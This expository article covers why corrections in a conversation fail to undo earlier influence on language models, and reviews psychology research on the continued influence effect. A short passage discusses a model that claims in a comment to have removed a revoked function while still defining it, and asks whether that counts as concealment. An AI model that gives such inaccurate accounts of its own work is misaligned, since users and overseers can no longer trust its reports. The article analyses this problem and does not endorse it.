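# Why In-Context Corrections Fail to Undo Earlier Influence on Language Model Behaviour

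## What counts as a failed correction

Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people steer these assistants mostly by writing messages that state facts, set rules, and correct both as the work goes on. Suppose a user tells an assistant that a meeting is on Thursday and later writes, "Correction: the meeting is on Monday." The assistant acknowledges the change. But when the user later asks for a reminder on the day before the meeting, the assistant sets one for Wednesday.

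A single mistake like this proves little, because models also get dates wrong when nobody has misled them. The correction has failed only if the cancelled Thursday made the mistake more likely than it would have been if the user had written Monday from the start. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested nine models on short texts of this kind and found that eight of the models still biased their later predictions towards the old value.

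Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the continued influence effect. Retracting a piece of information often fails to reverse its influence on judgments and inferences, as Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) describe in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. The effect can appear even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

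### Context, attention and stored states

The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, contrasts it with the much larger body of text the model learned from in training, and likens it to a working memory. In an ordinary conversation, every message and reply stays in the context in full, so after the correction it contains both "Thursday" and "Monday". But in very long conversations, some applications drop or summarise the oldest turns to make room.

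The model processes this text in order, in small pieces that are usually words or parts of words. For each piece, it computes long lists of numbers, called stored states, which depend on that piece and everything before it. At each later position, an operation called attention combines the stored states of earlier positions, giving some more weight than others, and the model uses the result to predict the next word.

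The model computes its states for "Thursday" before the correction arrives, and later text does not change them. The correction adds new states, and it succeeds to the extent that later positions use these instead of the old ones. Ding points out that the architecture alone does not determine which states later text will use, so experiments are needed to find out.

A model has to draw on earlier messages to hold a conversation, so some influence from earlier text is not in itself a defect. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, therefore asks more narrowly whether an explicit attempt at recovery returns the model to the behaviour it would have shown if the false claim had never entered the conversation.

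### Four kinds of correction

In the broad sense, a correction is any later message meant to cancel the effect of earlier content. These messages differ in the information they give the model.

| Kind | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | says that earlier information was false, without supplying the truth | "I was wrong, the meeting isn't on Thursday." |
| Replacement | supplies the right information in place of the wrong | "Correction: the meeting is on Monday." |
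| Revocation | withdraws an earlier instruction or rule | "You no longer need to add a log function to the code." |
| Reset instruction | tells the model to ignore earlier content that stays in the context | "Ignore what I said about the meeting and check the calendar." |

After a retraction, the model has to find the right answer in the rest of the context or in what it learned in training. A replacement adds the right answer to the context, but the old answer is still there.

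A revoked rule, unlike a false statement, was valid when the model followed it, so the work done under it was correct at the time. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding assistant to define a helper function called audit_log in every solution and withdraws the requirement some tasks later. If the assistant keeps defining the function, that is a relapse, meaning output that still obeys a revoked rule when no rule in force requires it. The last condition matters because users cannot revoke every rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. A later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level, and the model should then normally ignore the earlier one. Users can therefore withdraw their own rules but generally not those set by the application's developer, so an assistant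 that keeps following a developer's rule after a user tries to withdraw it has not relapsed.

Real messages often mix the kinds. In the retraction that Shnaidman tested, the user writes "I was wrong earlier. My previous claim about the answer was incorrect," and then asks the model to ignore the claim. That request is partly a reset instruction. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which studies whether false claims in a conversation stop models from producing facts they otherwise could, uses a purer reset instruction: "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims." This wording does not identify any particular claim as false, so the model must infer what to disregard.

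### Measuring what is left

To say how far a correction has failed, one needs to know how the same model behaves on the same question when the earlier content was never in the context. This is the clean baseline. Residual influence is the difference between behaviour after the correction and that baseline:

residual influence = p(wrong answer after the correction) − p(same answer in the clean baseline)

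Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives the wrong answer, Sydney, a probability of 0.10. A user then insists that the capital is Sydney, and the probability rises to 0.90. When the user retracts the claim, the probability falls to 0.30. The residual influence is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The false claim added 0.80, and the correction removed 0.60 of that, or 75%.

The other two figures are misleading without the clean baseline. The fall from 0.90 to 0.30 looks like a near-complete success, while 0.30 on its own overstates the damage, since a third of it was there before the user said anything. This distortion varies by question. When Shnaidman grouped wrong answers by their initial plausibility to the models, the least plausible third stood at 0.23 after a reset instruction and the most plausible third at 0.59. But the baselines were almost zero and 0.30, so the residual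 influence was 0.23 and 0.30, a much smaller gap. Research on people uses the same kind of comparison. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation* describes a baseline group that never receives the false information.

The right clean baseline depends on the correction. For the meeting example, it is a conversation in which the user gives Monday as the day from the start, because a model given no day has a different question to answer. A word may also become likelier simply because it has appeared. Ding controls for this by comparing the corrected text with one in which the first sentence reads "The dinner is on Thursday," so that Thursday appears just as often but never as the day of the meeting. This test is stricter than the plain formula, which counts the effect of mere mention as part of the residue. Ding also measures the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the old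 value and the new, so those results cannot be compared directly with differences in probability.

Many tasks have no short list of possible answers whose probabilities can be measured. For these, experimenters can count how often a behaviour occurs in each condition and subtract one condition's rate from the other's. Zhu uses small programs to check whether a model's code contains the withdrawn function. If the function has an arbitrary name, the clean baseline should be close to zero, since a model is unlikely to invent that name unprompted.

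The difference can also be negative. On one of two sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Shnaidman tested, gave the user's wrong answer less probability after a reset instruction than it had with no false claim in the context. Such a correction overshoots the clean baseline, so it has not restored the model's earlier behaviour either.

How large a difference should count as failure is partly a matter of choice. Shnaidman's strict criterion allows an average difference of at most 0.025 in either direction. It also requires that accuracy and the probability of the correct answer be close to their clean values, and that the model not become noticeably less certain overall. These extra conditions are sensible because a model could stop favouring Sydney and still be worse at finding Canberra. The residue of 0.20 in the invented example is eight times the 0.025 limit.

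### Why a correct answer is not enough

In the Australian example, Canberra might well have a probability of 0.65 after the correction. A program that always takes the model's most likely answer would return Canberra, and a test that scores only final answers would record a full recovery even though the residue remains. Assistants commonly draw their words at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, so over a hundred conversations the model would name Sydney about thirty times, compared with ten in the clean baseline. The residue may also matter in a single conversation if a later, harder question leaves the two candidates closer in probability.

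Some questions are too hard for the model, so the earlier claim isn't to blame for every wrong answer. Shnaidman therefore separately counts the questions that a model answers correctly in the clean context but wrongly after the false claim and the correction, because these are the errors that the history could have caused.

### Acknowledging a correction and acting on it

The assistant in the opening example said that it had noted the change, and it could presumably have repeated the new date if asked. Applying the correction while setting a reminder is a different task, because the assistant has to use the new date without being asked about it directly.

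Models can systematically fail to follow instructions that they restate correctly. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models write research proposals under fixed rules while a user kept pressing for improvements such as more novelty. After most turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the rules. The models did this almost perfectly, yet for most of them more than half of the final proposals stretched or broke at least one rule. The rules were still in force, so this is not a case of residual influence. But it shows that a correct restatement is weak evidence about what a model will do, and there is no obvious reason why restating a correction should be stronger evidence.

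Zhu reports the same split for revoked rules. The assistant sometimes defines audit_log right beside a comment stating that it has removed the function as requested. Zhu concludes that a model's reports about which rules apply cannot replace a check of its behaviour. A simple search for the name audit_log is not an adequate check, because it would wrongly count a relapse when the assistant mentions the function only to explain that it is gone.

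For agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, the correction also has to change work already under way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a situation where the correction is in the transcript but the plan, the choice of files and the half-written code still follow the earlier decision. An agent may confirm the new requirement and then continue from that code.

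### Trained knowledge, refusal and concealment

Some errors after a correction come from the model's training rather than from the conversation. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) separates knowledge stored in a model's parameters during training from information in the context, and notes that models often ignore the context when the two conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes these conflicts from contradictions within the context. The meeting example is of the second type, because both dates come from the user and the model learned nothing about that meeting in training. The capital of Australia example involves both types, because the model learned an answer in training, before the user made any claim.

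If the model's own knowledge is firm, the false claim may never have influenced its behaviour. In that case, a residual influence of zero is not evidence that the correction worked. It is therefore useful to measure behaviour in the clean context, after the false claim and after the correction.

A model may also fail to follow a correction for reasons other than residual influence. It may decline openly, for instance because it cannot do what the user asks, and OpenAI wants its models to be explicit when that happens. It may also have a reason to doubt the correction. If a calendar entry in the context still gives Thursday, the assistant should point this out. The clean baseline would have to include the same entry, so that subtracting the baseline removes the entry's effect.

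Concealment is a stronger charge than residual influence, which is only a difference between two measured behaviours. A model conceals if it gives a false account of what it is doing although it has the true one available. The comment beside audit_log could be concealment, but it could equally arise if the model draws on the revocation when it writes the comment and on the old rule when it writes the function. Establishing concealment would take separate evidence.

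## What experiments on people have found

People can also repeat a correction accurately and still reason from the information it retracted. The psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow showed this in 1988 with a series of short reports about a warehouse fire, and researchers have reused the story ever since. The design lets them measure separately whether people remember a correction and whether they use it.

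### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 messages about the investigation of the fire, one to a page. The students read at their own pace and were told not to turn back. For most of them, the fifth message falsely claimed that a storage closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In a later message, a police investigator said the closet had been empty. This corrects the claim about the closet but offers no other cause for the fire, so it is a retraction as far as the cause is concerned.

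One group read the retraction immediately after the claim, and another read it near the end of the booklet. A control group served as the baseline. Its version of the fifth message described the closet as empty, and nothing later contradicted this.

After reading, the students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions tested facts from the messages. Ten more called for inferences, such as why the fire was so intense or why an insurer might refuse to pay. A student can answer these without mentioning the closet, so an answer that blames paint, gas or careless storage suggests that the false claim still influences the student's reasoning. The last two questions checked whether the student had noticed any correction. A coder who did not know which group a student belonged to scored the answers.

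| Group | Inferences that fit the false claim | Direct references to paint or gas | Recalled the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.3 | 1.0 | not applicable |
| Immediate retraction | 4.0 | 3.5 | 90.9% |
| Late retraction | 3.5 | 2.7 | 100% |

The residual influence was 2.7 inferences per student after an immediate retraction and 2.2 after a late one, a difference that was not reliable. Forgetting cannot explain the result, because nearly everyone recalled the retraction and the pattern stayed the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the few who did not.

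Every student who read the false claim also read its retraction, so the experiment cannot show how much the retraction reduced the claim's influence. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added a group that read the claim without a retraction. These students made 3.88 inferences that fitted the claim, on average, and students who also read the retraction made 3.40, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They made 1.13 such inferences, although 80% of them could recall what the shop sold. This group controls for mere mention, as the sentence about dinner on Thursday does in Ding's test of language models. Compared with this group, the claim added 2.75 inferences, and the retraction removed 0.48 of them, or about 17%. In a second experiment, a plain retraction had even less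 effect (4.14 inferences, against 4.32 without it), but a retraction that came with evidence of arson reduced the inferences more.

The same paper shows why the questions have to be indirect. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% of all the students named the paint and gas, but 64.5% referred to these materials at some point without any sign of doubt.

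Later experiments with this design usually find that retractions have a larger effect than they did in 1993, typically cutting references to the false claim by about half.

### Does the result replicate?

Researchers often report such results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. In the best-known version of the warehouse experiment, which Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, d was 1.52. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the retracted claim scored higher than about 94% of the control group.

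*I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated that version online with 44 French speakers. For each of six inference questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the false claim. Those who had read the claim and its retraction gave that answer an average of 21.7 points out of 60. The control group gave it 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would produce. The effect (d = 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29) was less than half as large as the original, and the small sample leaves its true size very uncertain. The two groups remembered the story equally well.

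An earlier online attempt by Connor Desai and Reimers had a less clear outcome. Their control group never read the original claim, but it did read the correction, which mentioned a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders". This group referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had read both the claim and the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers interpreted this as continued influence, arguing that the correction alone could have planted the idea. Laurent and colleagues object that the same result would appear if the correction had worked perfectly. The objection is sound, because without a control group that read nothing about paint or gas cylinders, the experiment cannot show which interpretation is right.

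### What the pooled results measure

These experiments can compare people who saw a false claim and its correction with two other groups. The comparison with people who saw only the claim measures how much the correction reduced its influence, and the comparison with people who saw neither measures how much influence remains. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, can estimate either quantity, and some apparent disagreements between meta-analyses come from confusing the two.

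Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, used experiments with 6,878 participants to estimate how much corrections reduce the influence of false claims and how much influence remains. The material included the warehouse fire, a traffic accident and a candidate's alleged donations from a convicted felon, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking study suggests ways to counter misinformation and correct 'fake news'* (2017). The false claims had very large effects (d = 2.41 to 3.08). The corrections had effects of 1.14 to 1.33, and the effects that remained after correction were 0.75 to 1.06. Dividing the remaining effect by the original one suggests that roughly a quarter to just under half of the influence remained.

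A later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019), found that far less influence remained after correction. It pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and reported a correlation of −0.05 between correction and remaining influence, equivalent to a d of about 0.1. The result is only just statistically significant (p = .045). Part of the gap between the two estimates may come from the choice of experiments, since the 2017 estimate rests on only eight research reports. The estimates differ too much for a single number to represent the size of the continued influence effect in people.

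The measured effect of corrections also varies with the material. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found a moderate average effect on belief, with a correlation of .35. The correlation was .48 for misinformation that experimenters had made up and only .14 for real-world misinformation. The warehouse fire story is made up, and readers have no earlier opinion about it to defend, so it should be relatively easy to correct.

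A 2023 meta-analysis of false claims about science concluded that attempts to debunk them were on average unsuccessful, with a d of 0.11 that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this null result came from pooling the two comparisons. The meta-analysis had counted the effect of corrections as positive numbers and the remaining influence of the false claims as negative numbers, then averaged them. The research-methods blog Data Colada compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost gives zero, although the dieter lost half the weight they wanted to lose.

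Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to*, defend the method of their meta-analysis. Only 28% of the experiments allowed both comparisons, so combining the two let them use far more of the data. They also note that zero on their scale means that correction and persistence are equal. But this supports the critics on the main point, because readers who want to know whether corrections work would take zero to mean that they do nothing. Analysed separately, the corrections had a modest effect that was clearly above zero (d = 0.39).

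Their reply also gives a reason to treat all these averages with caution. Suspiciously few published experiments on what corrections achieve found that the correction failed, and suspiciously few on persistence found that little persisted. Chan and Albarracin suggest that researchers avoid publishing studies that fail to show the effect they were looking for. If so, the literature exaggerates both the power of corrections and the influence that survives them.

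Whether corrections help overall is less controversial. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* concludes from the meta-analyses that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

### Refuted accusations against political candidates

In the warehouse experiments, people explain an event. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) studied judgements about people in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. In two online experiments, with 437 and 517 Americans in the main analyses, participants read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each one. The posts were either an accusation of misconduct followed by a factual refutation, an accusation followed by a neutral post, or two neutral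 posts. Cohen and colleagues varied which candidates were accused between participants, so that a particular candidate's appeal could not produce the result.

Participants rated candidates with a refuted accusation lower than candidates whom nobody had accused. Immediately after the posts, d was 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. It fell to 0.27 in both after about half an hour, and in the second experiment it was still 0.27 two days later. Participants were also less likely to choose these candidates in mock elections. (Each participant rated all three kinds of candidate, and Cohen and colleagues scaled d by how much the differences varied from person to person, so these values are not directly comparable with those from the warehouse studies.)

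The refutations still removed most of the accusations' effect. In an analysis that took the initial ratings into account, a refuted accusation lowered a candidate's rating by about a quarter as much as an unrefuted one.

Participants remembered accusations better than refutations. To test whether this explained the remaining damage, Cohen and colleagues looked only at candidates for whom a participant could later tell exactly which posts had appeared and which had not. The lower ratings persisted (d = 0.33 and 0.41 for the immediate ratings). The evidence from the mock elections is weaker. In the second experiment, the effect was no longer statistically significant under this restriction, but only 49 participants had enough usable choices.

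The effect on immediate ratings was larger in people who said they relied on intuition, people who knew less about digital media, and younger participants. Political orientation made no difference.

### Retractions that seem to work

In some experiments on impressions of people, researchers detected no remaining influence from a false claim after it was retracted. Ecker and Rodricks told participants in 2020 that a fictional student had slapped his girlfriend, then retracted the claim, and found no lasting effect on how participants judged him. Mickelberg, Walker, Ecker and others published four experiments in 2024 that also found no lasting effect, even though they had added details that fitted the false claim.

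Participants in the 2024 experiments rated the person each time new information arrived, which may have drawn their attention to the most recent item, the retraction. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, therefore ran three further experiments, each with about 300 people, who gave their ratings only at the end.

Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral. One described something bad he had done, and another was consistent with it but didn't prove it. In the first experiment, these statements said that John had an affair with his best friend's wife and that he and his own wife saw a marriage therapist. One group later read a statement marked "RETRACTION", which said that John had not had the affair. A second group saw no retraction, and a control group read a neutral statement in place of the affair. All three groups then rated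 how likeable John was on a seven-point scale.

| False claim about John | Loss of likeability without a retraction | Loss remaining after the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 (significant) |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | 0.69 | none (0.08 above control, not significant) |

Only the claim about the dog had a statistically reliable effect after its retraction. The inference questions, such as those about John's relationship with his friend's wife, showed the same pattern. Two of the three new experiments found no reliable effect even without repeated ratings, so the repeated ratings cannot fully explain why the 2024 experiments found no effect.

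Only one of the three experiments detected a lasting effect, but their results conflict less than this suggests. In both the affair and dog experiments, about a fifth of the loss in likeability remained. The affair had reduced likeability less to begin with, so the remaining effect was harder to detect. Mickelberg and colleagues found that the two null results were not strong enough to show that any remaining effect was negligible, and pooling all three experiments was also inconclusive. They suggest that the effect may be real but small, in which case studies of the usual size would sometimes find it and sometimes miss it.

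That could also explain part of the difference from the political experiments, where every participant judged candidates of all three kinds, so small effects were easier to detect. Mickelberg and colleagues also suggest that a false claim's influence may last longer when the claim fits a stereotype, such as distrust of politicians, and John belongs to no particular group. The corrections differed too, because an experimenter's flat statement that something did not happen leaves little room for doubt, while a reader might reasonably hesitate over a refutation on social media. No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly.

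### False feedback and inadmissible evidence

Evidence that discredited information still influences people is older than the warehouse story. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard reported in 1975 that people who had received false feedback on a task still judged their ability by it after the experimenters told them in a debriefing that it was false. The same happened when people judged the ability of someone they had observed. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

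The debriefing is a different kind of correction from the message about the empty closet. Participants learn that the feedback was worthless, but not whether they are good or bad at the task. This is support withdrawal, which means taking back one reason for a conclusion without saying that the conclusion is false. A participant who still feels competent has not contradicted the debriefing. Researchers can see the error only by comparing participants, because invented feedback gives nobody grounds to rate their ability higher or lower.

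*Debriefing works* (2023) reports that a debriefing succeeded after a study that used fake news, but notes that a general debriefing is typically insufficient and that the experimenter has to debunk the specific false information. Fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers from the preceding six years reported doing this, so some participants may have left those experiments still believing what the researchers had invented.

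Courts use another kind of correction, in which a judge tells jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence without saying that it is false. For language models, this would be called a reset instruction. Carretta and Moreland tested such instructions in 1983. According to Johnson and Seifert, participants remembered the instruction when asked about it, but the evidence still influenced their judgements, compared with those of people who had never seen it. Cohen and colleagues report that inadmissible evidence also tends to affect the verdicts of real juries.

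A juror in this position has a harder task than a reader of the warehouse story. A reader who blames the gas cylinders has the facts wrong, but inadmissible evidence can be true, so the juror may have to reach a verdict while ignoring something he or she correctly believes.

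## Why retractions fail in people and what makes them work better

Readers of the warehouse story have less excuse for relying on information they should set aside than jurors who have heard inadmissible evidence. Psychologists have offered five explanations for why readers still rely on it. Several could be true at once, and the experiments mostly provide evidence about how much each one explains.

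### A gap in the story

As people read about an event, they build a mental model of it from what the text says and their own inferences about causes and consequences. The warehouse retraction removes the cause of the fire from this model and puts nothing in its place. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2019) summarises the gap explanation, according to which people prefer a coherent but incorrect model to a correct but incomplete one.

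If this is right, a false claim should be harder to retract when it explains more, and a correction should work better when it supplies another cause. Both predictions have support. Johnson and Seifert's result with evidence of arson fits the second. Hey and colleagues report from earlier research that continued influence is stronger when the false claim is central to the causal story. An alternative explanation weakens this influence but often does not remove it. In the six experiments of *To be continued*, with 1,446 participants, people frequently relied on information they recognised as misleading. The reasons they gave, its relevance and explanatory value, also fit this account.

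A gap cannot be the whole explanation. The refuted accusations in Cohen and colleagues' experiments explained no event, yet they still damaged the candidates' ratings. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, compared the warehouse fire with a similarly structured story about a van crash, in which readers were told that the driver had been drinking and then that this was false. Both retractions left the same kind of gap. But people who read a plain retraction referred to the false cause about a third as often as uncorrected readers in the warehouse story, and only about a nineteenth as often in the van story. With some 20 people in each group, the second figure is very imprecise (the 95% interval runs from an eighth to a forty-second), but its interval does not overlap with the one for the warehouse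 story.

### Failing to recall the retraction in time

People may remember both the false claim and the retraction. On this view, the claim comes to mind automatically when someone thinks about the fire, while recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. The near-perfect recall in the warehouse experiments is consistent with this, because a person can remember a retraction when asked about it and still not think of it while explaining the fire.

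The retrieval explanation predicts that a false claim will regain influence as memory of the correction fades. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, tested this with 612 Americans, who rated their belief in 16 true and 16 false statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Two thirds of them then read a correction of each false statement and a confirmation of each true one. They rated their belief again immediately and a month later, and each time they also said whether the experimenters had told them that the statement was true or false. Belief in the false statements fell sharply and then crept back. To measure the rebound, the researchers calculated

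b = (d − i) / (p − i)

where p is belief before the correction, i is belief immediately after it and d is belief a month later. If someone's belief falls from 7 to 2 and then rises to 4, b is 2/5, or 0.4.

After adjustment for measurement error, memory of the corrections accounted for 66% of the variation in this rebound. The rate of forgetting quadrupled over the month, while the rate at which people remembered a correction and believed the falsehood anyway stayed the same. The link between memory and belief is a correlation, though, and some of the causation could run the other way, since someone who still believes a statement may guess that the experimenters called it true. The study also does more to explain why corrections wear off over time than why they fail within minutes, as in the warehouse experiments.

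An experiment by Hey and colleagues provides the best evidence that retrieval failure is not enough to explain why retractions fail. They had 435 people read a report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said that there was no evidence against the company. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of errors. Half the participants learned which kind of source the reporter was just before reading the reporter's statement, and the other half learned it only after reading the statement and answering questions about the situation.

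All of them therefore knew about both sources well before the final questions, which came after a 45-minute delay. Yet the sources' credibility affected only those who had known it in advance. It should have affected both groups if people weigh up the claim and the retraction when they answer. Some participants in the late group may not have recalled what they had learned about the sources, but Hey and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the result.

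### Failing to combine old and new information

This suggests that retractions can fail when people first read them. To update their mental model, readers have to notice that the retraction conflicts with the earlier claim and then revise everything that depended on that claim. If they miss some of it, their later judgements will rest on a model that still contains part of the falsehood.

Hey and colleagues measured this by asking nine questions about the situation after the original claim and again after the retraction. The more a participant's answers after the retraction still reflected the original claim, the more that participant agreed with it at the end (a correlation of .57). Surprisingly, among participants who knew the sources' credibility in advance, answers given before the retraction predicted the final judgements about as well as answers given after it. Hey and colleagues infer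 that the revision created a second mental model beside the first instead of overwriting it, and that both remained accessible. If so, integration and retrieval are hard to separate, because the two versions of the story can compete when someone needs an answer. The experiment shows what predicts agreement with the false claim, but it had no group that never read the claim, so it cannot show how much of that agreement is residual influence.

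Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022) tried to disrupt integration directly in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*. People tend to divide experience into episodes when they change location, and walking into another room can make it harder to remember what happened in the last one. So a retraction read in a new room should be harder to connect with the original claim, and the claim should keep more of its influence.

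In the first experiment, students read a false explanation of an event, such as an emergency landing, and then either stayed where they were or moved to a room with different lighting, furniture and smell before reading the correction. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliance on the false explanation averaged 4.00 for those who stayed and 3.57 for those who moved. In the second experiment, participants played a detective in virtual reality. They found evidence against a homeowner's son at the crime scene and then read emails that cleared him, either at the scene or at a police station. Reliance was 4.24 for those who stayed and 3.43 for those who moved. The evidence that moving helped is weak, but the data were about 14 times more likely if moving made no difference than if it increased reliance as had been predicted.

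Sanderson and colleagues conclude that their results fit the retrieval explanation better, but they did not check whether the move had disrupted integration. People who read the emails at the police station also had one fewer change of scene between the retraction and the questions, which could have made the retraction easier to recall. Brain imaging evidence is also inconclusive. One study found unusual activity in regions involved in combining information while people read retractions, but a follow-up did not find this, and its results pointed to retrieval instead.

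### Not believing the retraction

People can also remember a retraction but not believe it. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) gave participants a story about a minibus accident in which the passengers were first described as elderly, and this was later corrected. As Swire-Thompson and colleagues recount, over 40% of the participants who remembered the correction did not believe it, and they used the false information about as often as people who had never received a correction. O'Rear and Radvansky suggested that continued influence might arise only in people who disbelieve the retraction, which would undermine the explanations based on memory.

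Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, point out that O'Rear and Radvansky asked about belief straight after the inference questions, so participants may have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify the answers they had just given. In their second experiment, Ecker and Antonio had 68 students rate the credibility of each message as they read it. Twenty-three gave the highest possible rating to a retraction from a trustworthy source. Their reliance on the false claim still averaged 4.83 out of 10, compared with 3.13 when students had never read the claim.

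A false claim can therefore persist even when people believe its retraction. Unusually, though, the retractions in this experiment did not reduce reliance on the false claim at all. On average, the students rated the false claims as more credible than the retractions. They could give both messages the top rating, so a student who gave it to the retraction may still have believed the claim.

### When continued reliance is rational

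Disbelief is not always a mistake. If two fallible people contradict each other, the one who speaks last does not automatically deserve to win. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much belief should remain. It is easiest to apply with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after both statements = starting odds × L(claim) × L(retraction)

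Here, L is the probability that someone would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. For the retraction, both probabilities must account for the speaker already knowing what the first person said.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the closet held gas cylinders, which is odds of 0.25. An employee then says that it did. The reader thinks the employee would say this with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so L is 4. This raises the odds to 1 and the probability to 50%. The owner of the warehouse then denies it. The reader thinks the owner would do so with probability 0.9 if the closet had been empty and 0.45 if it had held cylinders, since the owner might fear losing the insurance money. L is therefore 0.5, which lowers the odds to 0.5 and the probability to 33%.

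This reader is right to end up 13 percentage points above the starting value. To bring belief back to 20%, the denial would have to be as informative as the original claim, which means that an owner with cylinders would deny having them with a probability of only about 0.23. But if the employee credibly admits to having confused two closets, the original statement is no longer evidence, and the reader should go back to 20%.

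Madsen and colleagues applied this reasoning to four news stories of the usual kind. They asked 101 participants to estimate the relevant probabilities, including how reliable the sources were, and entered the group averages into a Bayesian model. Under the model, belief in the false claim should stay above its starting level after the retraction, while trust in the sources should fall.

The participants only partly matched these predictions. They trusted contradicted sources less, and they continued to agree with inferences based on the false claim. But when asked directly how likely the claim was, they gave probabilities below the model's starting level. They therefore seemed to rely on the claim too much when judging inferences and too little when judging its probability. Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) found in a fuller analysis, *The rational continued influence of misinformation*,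 that many individuals accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few made the update that the model requires.

The waterworks experiment also counts against the Bayesian account as a description of how people reason. A rational reader would use information about a source's reliability whenever it arrived, but participants who received it late made no detectable use of it. The account is more convincing as a standard for judging when residual influence is a mistake. By that standard, the warehouse readers still look mistaken, because the story gives them little reason to doubt the police investigator.

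### What improves a correction

Supplying an alternative explanation has the clearest support as a remedy. The corrections in Sanderson and colleagues' first experiment did this, for example by attributing the emergency landing to mechanical failure instead of bad weather. Among people who read these corrections, reliance on the false explanation averaged about 3.8 out of 10, compared with 6.5 in a separate online group that read no correction. Such a correction is a replacement in the terms used for language models, so people too seem to do better with a replacement than with a bare retraction.

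Warnings help somewhat if they come early. Scientific American's *Lingering Lies* describes a University of Western Australia study in which students read about a bus accident, and even explicit warnings about misinformation did not erase its influence. According to the original paper's title, such warnings "reduce but do not eliminate" the effect. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that inoculation, which prepares people for misleading information before they meet it, also reduces the effect. The benefit of early timing is consistent with the waterworks experiment, where knowledge about a source had an effect only if it came before the source's statement.

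Connor Desai and Reimers found no clear evidence that a retraction works better when it gives a reason for the error. They tested this with 365 people, who read the warehouse story as a series of social media posts. Some retractions only stated that the claim was false, while others added that it had been a lie or an honest mistake. Without a retraction, people referred to the paint and gas 2.9 times as often as after the plain version, 3.3 times as often as after the mistake version, and 2.8 times as often as after the lie version. The differences between the three versions were well within chance, and a smaller second experiment gave the same result. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that news of a lie may discredit the false claim but also make people suspicious of whoever corrects it.

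The evidence on trusted sources is mixed. Ecker and Antonio varied the trustworthiness (willingness to tell the truth) and expertise (ability to know it) of the person making the retraction. The table gives average reliance on the false claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What participants read | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | not tested | 3.13 |
| False claim without a retraction | 5.31 | 4.93 |
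| Retraction from an untrustworthy non-expert | 5.04 | not tested |
| Retraction from an untrustworthy expert | 5.19 | 5.88 |
| Retraction from a trustworthy non-expert | 4.37 | not tested |
| Retraction from a trustworthy expert | 4.33 | not tested |
| Retraction from the source rated highest on both | 4.55 | 5.24 |

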